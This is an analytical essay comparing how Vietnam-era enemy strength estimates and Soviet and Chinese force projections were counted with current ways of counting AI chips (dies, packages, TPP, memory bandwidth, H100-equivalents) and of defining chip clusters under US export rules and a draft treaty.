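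The agencies were trying to write a joint estimate for the President, and in September a delegation from Washington went to Saigon to settle the numbers. *Background Statement on Samuel A. Adams* (Walsh, 1975) gives the figures at each stage. Walsh, a senior CIA official, was answering charges by Adams, a former CIA analyst, that officials had fabricated the numbers.

| Category | Washington draft, August | MACV | Saigon agreement | Final estimate |
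|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 121,000 | 119,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Support staff | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Political organisers | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Irregulars | 120,000 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Total | 431,000–491,000 | 298,000 | 299,000–334,000 | 298,000–333,000 |

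The CIA and MACV were only 2,000 apart on regular troops. Irregulars made up 120,000 of the overall difference, and MACV objected more to the category than to the number. Its officers argued that the militia were not part of the military threat, were too varied to classify, and had left too little evidence for a count. The CIA accepted that they were not combat troops in the ordinary sense, but held that the United States was fighting the whole organisation, so an assessment of the enemy's capabilities had to include them.

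The two sides also had different standards of proof. MACV kept an order of battle, a list that includes a unit only when the evidence meets strict tests, such as the capture of prisoners or of a set number of documents from its headquarters. Walsh points out that such a list is always conservative and lags behind events. CIA analysts made an estimate, which fills known gaps with judgment and is usually much higher. In principle, two careful analysts could reach the two totals from the same files.

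MACV also had political reasons. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the CIA's own history of the dispute, says MACV had told the public for months that it was wearing the enemy down. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme in Saigon, opposed any figure for the irregulars because it would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". The head of MACV's order-of-battle section privately told a CIA colleague that he believed the figure was about 500,000 but had orders to stay within 300,000. The CIA was a party to the dispute, so its account needs some caution, but military officers later supported it on this point in court testimony.

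Walsh's account and the later history differ on who won. Walsh denies that the delegation accepted the military's numbers. He notes that the agreed figures for regular troops, support staff and guerrillas fell within the range of the Washington draft, and that MACV had raised its own. The history describes the final estimate as a crushing defeat for the CIA. Both descriptions fit the table. Washington got most of what it wanted on support staff and guerrillas, but the total was close to MACV's because it included no number for the irregulars.

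The finished estimate appeared on 13 November 1967. One archive lists it under a misleading title, the CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967). Its opening pages gave 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, a total of at most 208,000. An estimate from July 1966 had given 285,000 to 305,000 troops. A reader comparing the two would have seen enemy strength fall by almost 100,000, although the categories had changed in between. The 1967 estimate explained this further on, and added that earlier estimates had been too low for forces other than regular troops.

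Captured Viet Cong documents from early 1966 gave a total of 170,000 to 180,000 guerrillas, about twice the American figure. The CIA estimate attributes part of the difference to Communist officials who sometimes counted other groups as guerrillas. Even genuine internal records could not have settled the number of guerrillas until analysts knew whom the records included.

On 30 January 1968 the Communists launched the Tet Offensive, which struck 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals within two days. The CIA soon concluded that they had used many irregulars. MACV estimated that 77,000 people had taken part and that 38,600 had died. At the usual ratio of 1.5 wounded for each person killed, total casualties would have been 96,500, more than the whole attacking force. One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that the dead included people whom MACV did not count while they were alive.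 Exaggerated reports of enemy deaths could also explain it.

The Tet offensive weakened MACV's main reason for leaving irregulars out of the count, which was that they had no military value. It did not prove that the highest estimates were right. George Carver, who had led the delegation to Saigon, argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the attacks showed that the agreed figures had been about right. By May 1968 the CIA put the enemy at 450,000 to 600,000, including 90,000 to 140,000 irregulars. The military agencies stayed at 280,000 to 330,000 and still gave no number for the irregulars, and the two sides never agreed.

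### Inputs that nobody could check

Analysts often build a total by counting things they can see and multiplying by something they can't:

estimated total = number of units observed × assumed contents of each unit

An error in the assumed contents of each unit causes a proportional error in the total. If analysts count the units perfectly but assume each contains twice as much as it does, their estimate will be double the true total.

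By 1969, satellite photographs had helped the CIA identify 155 Soviet divisions, but its analysts had no official Soviet tables of what a division should contain. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Ground Forces Facing NATO* (1969) estimated that a combat-ready motorised infantry division had about 10,000 men and 186 tanks, and a tank division about 8,000 men and 314 tanks. The analysts had worked out the equipment of two divisions in East Germany in detail and judged them typical of the Soviet divisions there.

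Inside the Soviet Union, by contrast, 38 of the 54 divisions that the analysts assessed in the west and south lacked between 800 and 1,300 of the roughly 2,300 major items of equipment in a combat-ready division. The analysts could see parked vehicles but found it harder to tell how many soldiers lived in the barracks. If they had credited those 38 divisions with 10,000 men each, the total would have been 380,000, but at half strength the same divisions would have held 190,000.

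The same difficulty arose with support staff. Until 1973, American analysts believed that the Pact could run large air forces with very few support staff for the combat units. The CIA and DIA raised their estimate of air force personnel in the area from 112,000 to 202,000, mainly because new information contradicted that belief.

**Production rates.** The Pentagon's estimate of China's nuclear warheads is a current example. Its annual report of December 2025 put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024, up from what Erickson (2025), a specialist on China's military, quotes as the "low 200s" around 2020. That is an average of about 100 more a year. The Pentagon now thinks that production has slowed from that rate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but it still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The projection depends on a simple sum:

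future stockpile = present stockpile + warheads added per year × years

Starting from 600 warheads at the end of 2024, China would have 900 by the end of 2030 if it added 50 a year, and 1,200 if it added 100. It would need to add about 67 a year to reach 1,000 by then. Outsiders can photograph the factories and reactors, but they can't watch warheads being finished.

The rate also depends on plutonium, which China can't currently make in large quantities. The Pentagon expects two new reactors to restore that ability, according to Korda (2026) in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. The Pentagon judged that the first was probably still being tested, but Korda, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, thinks recent satellite images may show it operating.

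*The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the general then heading US Strategic Command as saying in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous American estimate. If he is right, past projections were consistently too low, which is a reason to distrust the assumed growth rate but doesn't supply a better one. In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035 if it kept up its pace, but it has not repeated that figure since.

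China has built three fields with room for up to 320 missile silos. Independent analysts found the fields on satellite images in 2021, so there is little doubt about the number of silos, but the number that contain missiles is much less certain. The Pentagon judged in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100. Korda and his colleagues, who monitor the fields with commercial satellites, had not found enough evidence to confirm this, though he acknowledges that the Pentagon may have used spies or intercepted communications.

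The number of warheads on each missile is a further unknown. A rough calculation, which is not the Pentagon's own method, shows how much it matters:

warheads in the fields = silos × share loaded × warheads per missile

The fields would hold 100 warheads if 100 silos were loaded with single-warhead missiles, and 640 if all 320 were loaded with missiles carrying two each. The higher total exceeds the Pentagon's figure for China's whole arsenal, yet photographs of the silos are compatible with both. START I avoided this problem by assigning a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type, while under New START inspectors checked on site. China is not party to either kind of arrangement.

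Definitions affect the Chinese figures as well. The Pentagon's December 2025 report refers to a "stockpile", but its report a year earlier projected more than 1,000 "operational" warheads, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*. A warhead in a central depot is clearly part of a stockpile, but whether it is operational depends on the definition. The Pentagon also added 50 to its estimate of China's intercontinental missile launchers, and Korda says it is unclear whether that includes launchers still under construction.

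### Why a narrow range can mislead

Analysts usually express uncertainty as a range. They add up the low figures for every category they include to get the low end, and the high figures to get the high end. A category they leave out adds nothing to either end, however large or uncertain it is.

The August 1967 draft estimate put enemy strength in South Vietnam at 431,000 to 491,000. The final estimate that year was 298,000 to 333,000, so the top of its range was 98,000 below the bottom of the draft's. A reader who saw only the final range would have thought the true figure was known to within about 6 percent either way.

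Leaving out the least understood group can even make an estimate look more precise. The CIA's range in May 1968 was 150,000 wide. Without the irregulars, it would have run from 360,000 to 460,000, a spread of 100,000, although the analysts knew no more than before. Estimates of how many AI chips China holds, which a later section examines, need the same scrutiny.

Stated error margins don't account for differences in definition. In 1973, the CIA and DIA were confident that their troop totals for the Warsaw Pact were within 15 percent of the truth. For the Vienna talks, those totals excluded 120,000 to 175,000 border guards and internal security troops, some of whom had tanks and fought almost as well as regular soldiers. Including them would have added 11 to 15 percent, about as much as the margin of error. NATO's count of 16,424 tanks had no error margin because governments had reported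 exact numbers, yet a different definition helped produce a figure of 30,690.

Written caveats do not necessarily solve the problem. The November 1967 estimate did mention the militia, but only deep in the text. There the CIA wrote that this self-defence force might have numbered about 150,000 in early 1966, that it had suffered heavy losses since, and that the agency could not estimate its present size with any confidence. The agency's later history concluded that such passages carried less weight with senior readers than the firm-looking numbers at the front. The CIA could have put the 150,000 in the same table as the other figures, with its date and a note that the present number was unknown. The table would have looked less precise, but readers would have known that the total left out a large group.

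## Choosing the unit: dies, chips or computing power

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, compared the sales of two generations of its chips to four large cloud companies. The companies had bought 1.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in 2024. In the first months of 2025 they had already bought 1.8 million packages of the next generation, Blackwell, containing 3.6 million dies, according to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025). A Hopper package has one large die and a Blackwell package has two, so the orders had grown by 38 percent in packages but had almost tripled in dies. A limit of two million units would have allowed the Blackwell purchases if it counted packages but forbidden them if it counted dies.

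### Dies and packages

Nvidia changed its definition of a GPU twice in about a year. At an event in 2025, the company said it would count each die as a GPU, starting with its Rubin generation. It named the first Rubin rack NVL144, although SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, pointed out that the rack would hold 72 packages, the same number as the earlier GB200 NVL72. By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to its old convention and was calling the rack NVL72, as CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports. Nvidia's product page now lists 72 Rubin GPUs per rack. If a law limited "GPUs" and left the definition to the manufacturer, the legal total for this rack would have doubled and then halved without any change to the hardware.

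Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two dies in one package. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter export controls, reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies from TSMC, and that its stockpile might be enough for about one million 910Cs. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, mentions nearly three million "TSMC-manufactured chips", apparently referring to the same purchases. A reader who took these for finished 910Cs would count twice as many as Huawei could make from the dies.

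An inspector can open a server and count the packages, because each is a separate component on a circuit board. Counting dies would mean removing the cooling equipment and sometimes damaging the package, so in practice the inspector would identify the model and look up how many dies it has. At the chip factory, an inspector could count dies but not packages, because the dies have not been packaged yet. Under a rule based on packages, Huawei's stockpile of dies would have counted as zero until assembly.

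A more serious weakness of die counts is that dies vary greatly in size. Nvidia's largest are about as big as a chip factory's printing equipment can expose in one step, while AMD spreads the arithmetic of its MI325X over eight smaller dies. A die count would treat one MI325X as eight H200s, although its peak speed is only about a third higher than an H200's. The rule would also have to be limited to compute dies, since the memory in the package consists of dies too.

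### Servers and racks

Racks are easier to find and trace than chips. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* relays a Bloomberg report that a Shanghai company offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a $14 million loan. The company put the rack's serial number on its loan application, and that number identified 72 chips that require a US licence to ship to China.

The rack is a poor measure of computing power, though. Rack models hold different numbers of chips, and an inspector would have to open the doors to learn whether every slot is full. Even full racks with the same number of chips can differ widely in speed. By Nvidia's peak figures for 4-bit calculations, a Rubin NVL72 is five times as fast as its Blackwell predecessor.

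### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) replaces the count of objects with a score. The formula is in Technical Note 2 to entry 3A090 of the US export-control list, the entry for advanced AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 and why 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longest input. If a chip has several processing units, their scores add up, and if different number formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

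An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its score is the same because the score is speed multiplied by bit length. A maker therefore cannot raise a chip's score by quoting its speed for shorter numbers. The note also requires speeds for dense matrices, where the chip works through every entry. Nvidia advertises a speed twice as high for matrices in which half the entries are zeros that the chip can skip. Using that figure by mistake would double the H100's score to 31,648.

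The November 2026 rule on remote access to data centres sets its limit at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar press estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so the two chips have the same TPP. Blackwell chips reach up to 10,000 trillion operations per second in Nvidia's 4-bit format, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), so 300 of them at that speed would reach the limit.

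For Rubin, the answer depends on the number format. The table applies the formula to the speeds that Nvidia publishes for it.

| Chip | Number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips in 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 16-bit | 989 | 15,824 | 758 |
| Blackwell | 4-bit | 10,000 | 40,000 | 300 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 64,000 | 188 |
| Rubin | 8-bit, training | 17,500 | 140,000 | 86 |
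| Rubin | 4-bit, training | 35,000 | 140,000 | 86 |
| Rubin | 4-bit, inference | 50,000 | 200,000 | 60 |

A full rack of 72 Rubin chips would score 4.6 million TPP by the 16-bit speed, 10.1 million by the training speeds and 14.4 million by the speed for inference (running a trained model). Only the last figure puts a single rack over the limit. The US formula uses the highest score, which rules out the 16-bit figure, but officials still have to decide whether the inference speed counts as a peak speed under the rule. A drafter could avoid the question by naming one format for all chips. However, a rule fixed at 16 bits would count a Rubin as four H100s, although by its 8-bit speed it equals almost nine.

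An older US rule has a similar ambiguity. It defines a supercomputer partly by a speed of 200,000 trillion "single-precision (32-bit)" operations per second. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 of Nvidia's H20 chips would reach this speed. The calculation used the chip's speed of 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, an Nvidia format that occupies 32 bits but is less precise than the ordinary 32-bit one. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion, a supercomputer would need about 4,500 chips to reach the threshold.

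An inspector can't see a chip's TPP, and the datasheet can change. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave Rubin's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor exchanges data with its memory, as 22 terabytes per second. Nvidia's product page later listed 19.2. To deal with both problems, the January 2026 export rule requires the applicant to explain any change to a model's specifications since launch, and the laboratory that tests the chips to pick its own sample from each batch. But a laboratory can measure only how fast a chip runs during the test, which is a lower limit on what the hardware can do because software may be limiting its speed.

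### The H20 and the case for a memory test

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, within the US export limits of the time. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, or 15 percent of the H100's. Yet the Institute for Progress reports that the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference.

Memory bandwidth explains the difference. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token the chip reads the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stored as one byte each, and answers one user at a time. The H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second and the H20 about 4.0, according to Nvidia's specifications, so reading the parameters once takes about 21 milliseconds on the H100 and 17.5 on the H20. The arithmetic for one token takes less than half a millisecond on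 either chip, so the H100's faster arithmetic hardly helps, and the H20 generates text about 19 percent faster.

The H20's advantage doesn't extend to all inference. When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the parameters once for the whole group but still has to do the arithmetic for each user, so the H100 catches up. The H100 is also far better at training. The 20 percent figure dates from November 2023, before Nvidia had sold many H20s, so it is probably a projection from the specifications and not a measurement. Even so, a sixfold difference in TPP is a poor guide to how fast two chips can serve a model.

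The Institute argues that this matters more than it used to because developers now use inference to build models as well as to run them. For example, they use it to generate training data and in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. In 2025 the Institute proposed that the government either restrict data-centre chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory or add memory bandwidth to the tests for controlled chips. The Institute considered the first option simpler to write and the second easier to update.

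The January 2026 rule does test bandwidth. An exporter to China or Macau can get case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory is a fast form of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that meet both conditions, but it doesn't explain why it set two conditions. Judging by the H20, the reason may be that a chip with a TPP just under 21,000 could otherwise have any amount of memory bandwidth and be far better at inference than its TPP implies. The bandwidth limit would not have stopped the H20 itself, whose bandwidth is well below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

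The definition of total DRAM bandwidth captures memory traffic even in unusual new designs, and other drafters could copy it. It covers memory inside the package and memory chips mounted beside the package. Traffic to more distant memory may be counted as interconnect bandwidth instead, but if it isn't, it must be counted as DRAM bandwidth.

Two pass-or-fail tests can sort chip models into permitted and restricted, but they can't produce a total for a hall with several models. The Bureau adds up only TPP when it compares exports with domestic sales. To include memory bandwidth in a total, a drafter would have to decide how much bandwidth counts as one unit of arithmetic, and the answer depends on what the chips are used for.

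### H100-equivalents

Readers find H100-equivalents easier to picture than millions of TPP. If an analyst converts by TPP, one Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the unit has all of TPP's strengths and faults. Other conversions give different ratios, so a threshold of "1,000 H100-equivalents" is incomplete without the measure used to convert.

CNAS used the H200 as its unit when it estimated how much computing power could reach China under the January 2026 rule. It converted AMD's chips by their 8-bit speed and Huawei's by TPP. Huawei's Ascend 910D was not yet on sale, so CNAS assumed from early reports that its TPP would be comparable to the H100's. Such an assumption is reasonable in an estimate that discloses it, as this one did, but a law that scored an unreleased chip this way would invite a dispute once the chip came out.

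An index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, shows how much the conversion depends on the task. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once if each had 262,000 tokens of text already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. By this measure, a GB300, a late Blackwell model, counts as eight H200s, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By Nvidia's 8-bit peak speeds, it counts as about 2.5.

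The growth rate of the world's stock therefore depends on the measure used. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the stock grew 4.6-fold by Epoch's inference index and 2.6-fold by peak 8-bit speed. Epoch's 90 percent range for the first figure, 4.2 to 5.1, reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies shipped. It doesn't account for the choice of task.

Epoch's index is closer to actual use than TPP, but it is also a calculation. When Epoch compared it with a real model's performance, that of Kimi K3, the GB300 handled about half as much as predicted. The index also leaves out software quality, which can improve after a chip is installed. An index that included software would be closer to real output, but if a legal limit used it, a data centre's total could change suddenly when someone wrote better code.

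### Counting chips or weighting them

The best argument for a simple chip count is that two inspectors in the same hall will get the same number. They don't need datasheets or laboratory tests, and they don't have to agree on which number format to use when measuring performance. The host can also keep the performance of its chips secret. If an agreement is meant to last a year or two, or only freezes what each side already has, a chip count is probably good enough, because the mix of chips will change little.

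Over a longer period, a limit on packages has the same defect as the 1972 launcher freeze, which did not limit warheads. A limit of 1,000 packages would allow 15.8 million TPP if they were H100s but 140 million if they were Rubins, even using the lower training score. It would also encourage manufacturers to put more silicon in each package, as they already do for commercial reasons.

A weighted limit holds computing power constant, so the number of chips it allows falls as chips get faster. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had an exception for small buyers, set at 26,900,000 TPP per end user per year according to a government notice, *New BIS License Type C75*. That is almost exactly 1,700 H100s, but only about 670 Blackwells or 190 Rubins at the training score. The November 2026 rule removed the exception, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), but its text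 could have stayed the same through all three generations if it had survived. The drawback of a weighted limit is that it depends on published speeds, which are open to dispute, as Rubin's figures show.

A rule can combine the two approaches by counting packages of each model and multiplying each count by a fixed score from a public table:

aggregate TPP = number of packages of each model × listed score, added up over all models

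An agreed table could list the computing power of each chip model, as START I's shared database listed the number of warheads for each missile type. Inspectors in the hall would have to check only the number and models of the packages, while specialists would debate number formats elsewhere, once per model. The table would need a default for new chips. START I counted a missile of disputed design at the largest number of warheads tested on it until the parties agreed, and a rule for chips could use the highest speed the manufacturer has claimed in any format. For a lasting limit on a mixed stock of chips, such a table seems better than a bare count or a performance test at each site.

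### Consumer and older chips

Every unit also needs a lower edge, or the count would include ordinary computers. The main US definition, in paragraph (a) of entry 3A090, covers a chip if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also covers one with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its "performance density" is at least 5.92, as Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) sets out. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's dies in square millimetres:

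performance density = TPP ÷ die area

This paragraph of the rule would cover a hypothetical chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300-square-millimetre die, where its density would be 6.7, but not on a 500-square-millimetre die, where its density would be 4. The rule includes the density test because many small, efficient chips can add up to the same total as a few large ones. The test also tends to leave out old chips, which fit less computing power into the same area.

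Nvidia's 2020 A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and falls just inside the definition. Its 2017 predecessor, the V100, falls outside, with a TPP of about 2,000 on a die of more than 800 square millimetres. Excluding a single V100 makes sense, because old hardware uses far more electricity for the same work, but excluding a large stock makes less sense. A million V100s would have a combined TPP of about 2 billion, equal to about 126,000 H100s, and a count limited to chips above the line would include none of them. As with the militia in Vietnam, the excluded chips could have their own line in the declaration, even if they do not count towards the limit.

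Gaming hardware is harder to separate because some of it is very fast. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, scores about 5,300 TPP, more than the A100. It has much less memory and lacks the fast links that let data-centre chips work together, but TPP measures neither. When the United States tightened its rules in 2023, it exempted chips intended for consumer applications, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). But a chip's intended use is judged from design documents and marketing, whereas an inspector who finds gaming cards in a data centre can see how they are being used, regardless of how the manufacturer advertised them.

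A physical feature would be easier to check. The Institute for Progress proposal relies partly on whether a chip has high-bandwidth memory fixed inside its package. Data-centre chips such as the H100 and H20 do, while gaming cards generally use cheaper memory mounted beside the processor. The test would work only while the fastest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, because it would miss a successful design that did without it.

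Setting the cutoff very low would not solve the problem either. Another entry on the US list, 3A991, includes chips that can perform 8 trillion operations per second, a speed that many recent laptop processors exceed. That entry brings only light controls for most destinations, so its breadth does little harm. A treaty that required a licence or an inspection for every such chip would cover hundreds of millions of private computers. The cutoff also matters for the newest US limit, the November 2026 control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that it covers chips in entry 3A090, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology.

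### Signs that a unit has gone stale

One sign is a group of new products just below a limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips partly by interconnect speed, the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a version of the H100 modified to comply. Chinese companies could buy it for almost seven months, and the Institute for Progress lists it among the main chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its best-known models. In October 2023 the Bureau replaced interconnect speed with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. It also began to require notification for some chips slightly below the new limits, which gives officials early warning when new designs cluster there.

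A growing gap between the score and useful output is harder to notice, because no individual product looks suspicious. Epoch's two growth rates, 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold, suggest such a gap between peak speed and inference output. The gap may not keep widening at that rate, because Epoch expects inference capacity per chip to grow by a factor of about 2.2 from the GB300 to Rubin, after growing eightfold from the H200 to the GB300. A regulator could run a fixed set of tasks on each new chip model and review the weights used in the score when the results move too far from the scores.

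Another sign is a change in how the industry counts, such as a manufacturer renaming its racks or publishing two peak speeds for one number format. The H100 will eventually disappear from data centres, and Huang joked in 2025 that once Blackwell was plentiful "you can't give Hopper away". The loss of the reference chip matters little if an H100-equivalent is defined as 15,824 TPP, much as engine power is still measured in horsepower. It is a problem if the unit is defined by the performance of a real H100 on current software, because the unit's meaning will then change.

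Replacing an outdated unit takes work and makes new totals hard to compare with old ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) received a complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand its first rule on AI chips. The Bureau disagreed, but it rewrote entry 3A090 to simplify the calculations after extensive discussions with its technical advisory committees. A reader who compares totals in the old and new units may see growth or decline that never happened, as with the estimates of Viet Cong strength in 1966 and 1967. Holders could avoid this by declaring their stock in both units for the first year or two, and a declaration that lists packages by model would let anyone recalculate the older totals.

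## Deciding which chips count as one cluster

A public table can set how much each chip counts, but a rule must still specify which chips to count together. If a company has 700 H100s in each of two towns, a limit of 1,000 per cluster allows them only if the two sites count as separate clusters. Drafters can group chips that share a building, a fast network, a task, an owner or a customer.

### Tests for adding chips together

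Counting by building is easiest for inspectors. They can visit the address and count what is inside, and satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment. A new hall takes months or years to build, although a crew can move servers between existing halls in days. Deciding where a site ends is hard, because large operators often build several halls side by side. A bill before the US Congress on the environmental effects of AI would cover any facility or connected group above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Electricity meters would show how much power a group of buildings used, but not which buildings belonged to the group. Counting by building can also combine unrelated chips, since many operators rent space in one hall to several companies.

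A network test checks whether the chips could work together. Chips training one model must exchange results repeatedly. Suppose two sites are training a 70-billion-parameter model and must exchange two bytes per parameter after every step. Each exchange is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 11 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second and just under 3 seconds at 400. If the arithmetic for each step takes five seconds and the chips wait for each exchange to finish, they are idle for about two-thirds of the time on the slower link and about a third on the faster one. Network speed is therefore a fair proxy for whether distant chips can train one model, but it becomes weaker as developers find training methods that need fewer exchanges.

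A rule that relies on network speed should refer to the maximum speed the equipment supports, not its current setting. Laying new cable between towns takes months, but an engineer can lower the speed of an existing link from a keyboard in minutes and raise it again just as fast. Inspectors can find a link's maximum speed from the model numbers of the switches and network cards.

Regulators usually care most about whether chips are working on the same task. The evidence is in the software that assigns jobs to chips and in records of network traffic, which the operator controls and outsiders can't see. Job assignments can also change in seconds, so a thousand chips might train one model on Monday and run a hundred unrelated jobs on Tuesday.

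Counting all of an owner's chips together prevents a company from dividing them among subsidiaries to stay under a threshold, but it also combines chips on different continents that could not easily train a model together. Verifying ownership requires company registers and shareholder records, which some countries keep private. US export controls already depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace ownership up to the last beneficiary. A sale of shares can change the owner, and therefore the count, in a day. The building, the chips and the computing service may also belong to three different companies, so the rule must specify which owner counts.

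Counting chips by customer attributes computing power to whoever uses it. The evidence is contracts, invoices and login records, and often the customer's own contracts with subtenants, because customers sublet. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warned that operators who only house their tenants' servers could be liable if restricted users were present through tenants or sub-tenants. Cloud companies rent chips by the hour, so a customer's total may change within a day.

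The task and the customer are closest to what most regulators want to control, but they are the hardest to prove and change the fastest. The three texts below combine the tests in different ways.

### Three definitions

Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, combined the building and network tests. Its reporting duty covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B to C, A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link. To be covered, a cluster also needed a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Whoever possessed the cluster had to report it, regardless of who used it. The order did not specify a number format, so the threshold was about 101,000 H100s by their 16-bit speed but about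 half as many by their 8-bit speed. It also did not specify whether a campus of several halls was a single data centre.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, treats chips as one cluster if they meet either the building test or the network test. Its definition of a "covered chip cluster" sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and servers in the same building can count together toward that limit whether or not a cable joins them. This makes sense for a treaty between rivals, because staff could cable the servers together between inspections.

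The draft would allow concentrations above the limit only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The limit is very low because the draft also restricts training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which a training run would require approval and monitoring. They would need about five years to reach 10^24, above which the draft would prohibit training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so many universities and small companies could own a covered cluster.

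The US interim final rule of November 2026 counts only the computing power that a data centre makes available to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country on the US arms-embargo list (Country Group D:5), which includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives such companies, or will give them, "access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'", as quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If a data centre with 100,000 chips serves only French and Japanese companies, none of its chips count.

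The limit applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers", which include "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition sets no minimum network speed.

Large cloud companies routinely do all three things, because customers want a service that keeps running when one building loses power. An operator that only stores backup copies at a second site meets part of the description, and it is unclear under the rule whether that is enough. A site might therefore count as linked because of how an operator handles backups, even though its connection is far too slow for training. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to covered companies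 from what they sell to everyone else.

The word "access" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a customer normally uses a tenth of a large pool but may use any idle chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as the access that covered companies receive, which suggests counting a tenth. But if the customer uses half the pool every weekend, the answer depends on whether the rule means average or peak use. A drafter could settle this by defining the count as the most chips the contract allows the customer to use at once.

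### 2,000 H100s at three sites

Suppose an operator has 2,000 H100s outside the United States, with 700 at each of two sites and 600 at a third, and one company headquartered in China rents them all. In one case, a fast network joins the sites and the operator runs them as a single pool. In the other, the sites are not connected. The table shows how each text would classify the chips in both cases, ignoring which operators each text binds. The last row is an older US control from 2023, explained below.

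| Text | Sites linked | Sites unlinked |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Three clusters, none reportable | Three clusters, none reportable |
| Draft treaty | One cluster of 2,000, covered | Three clusters, all covered |
| November 2026 rule | 31.6 million TPP, licence needed | 11.1, 11.1 and 9.5 million TPP, no licence needed |
| 2023 control, as the US government reads it | Licence needed | Licence needed |

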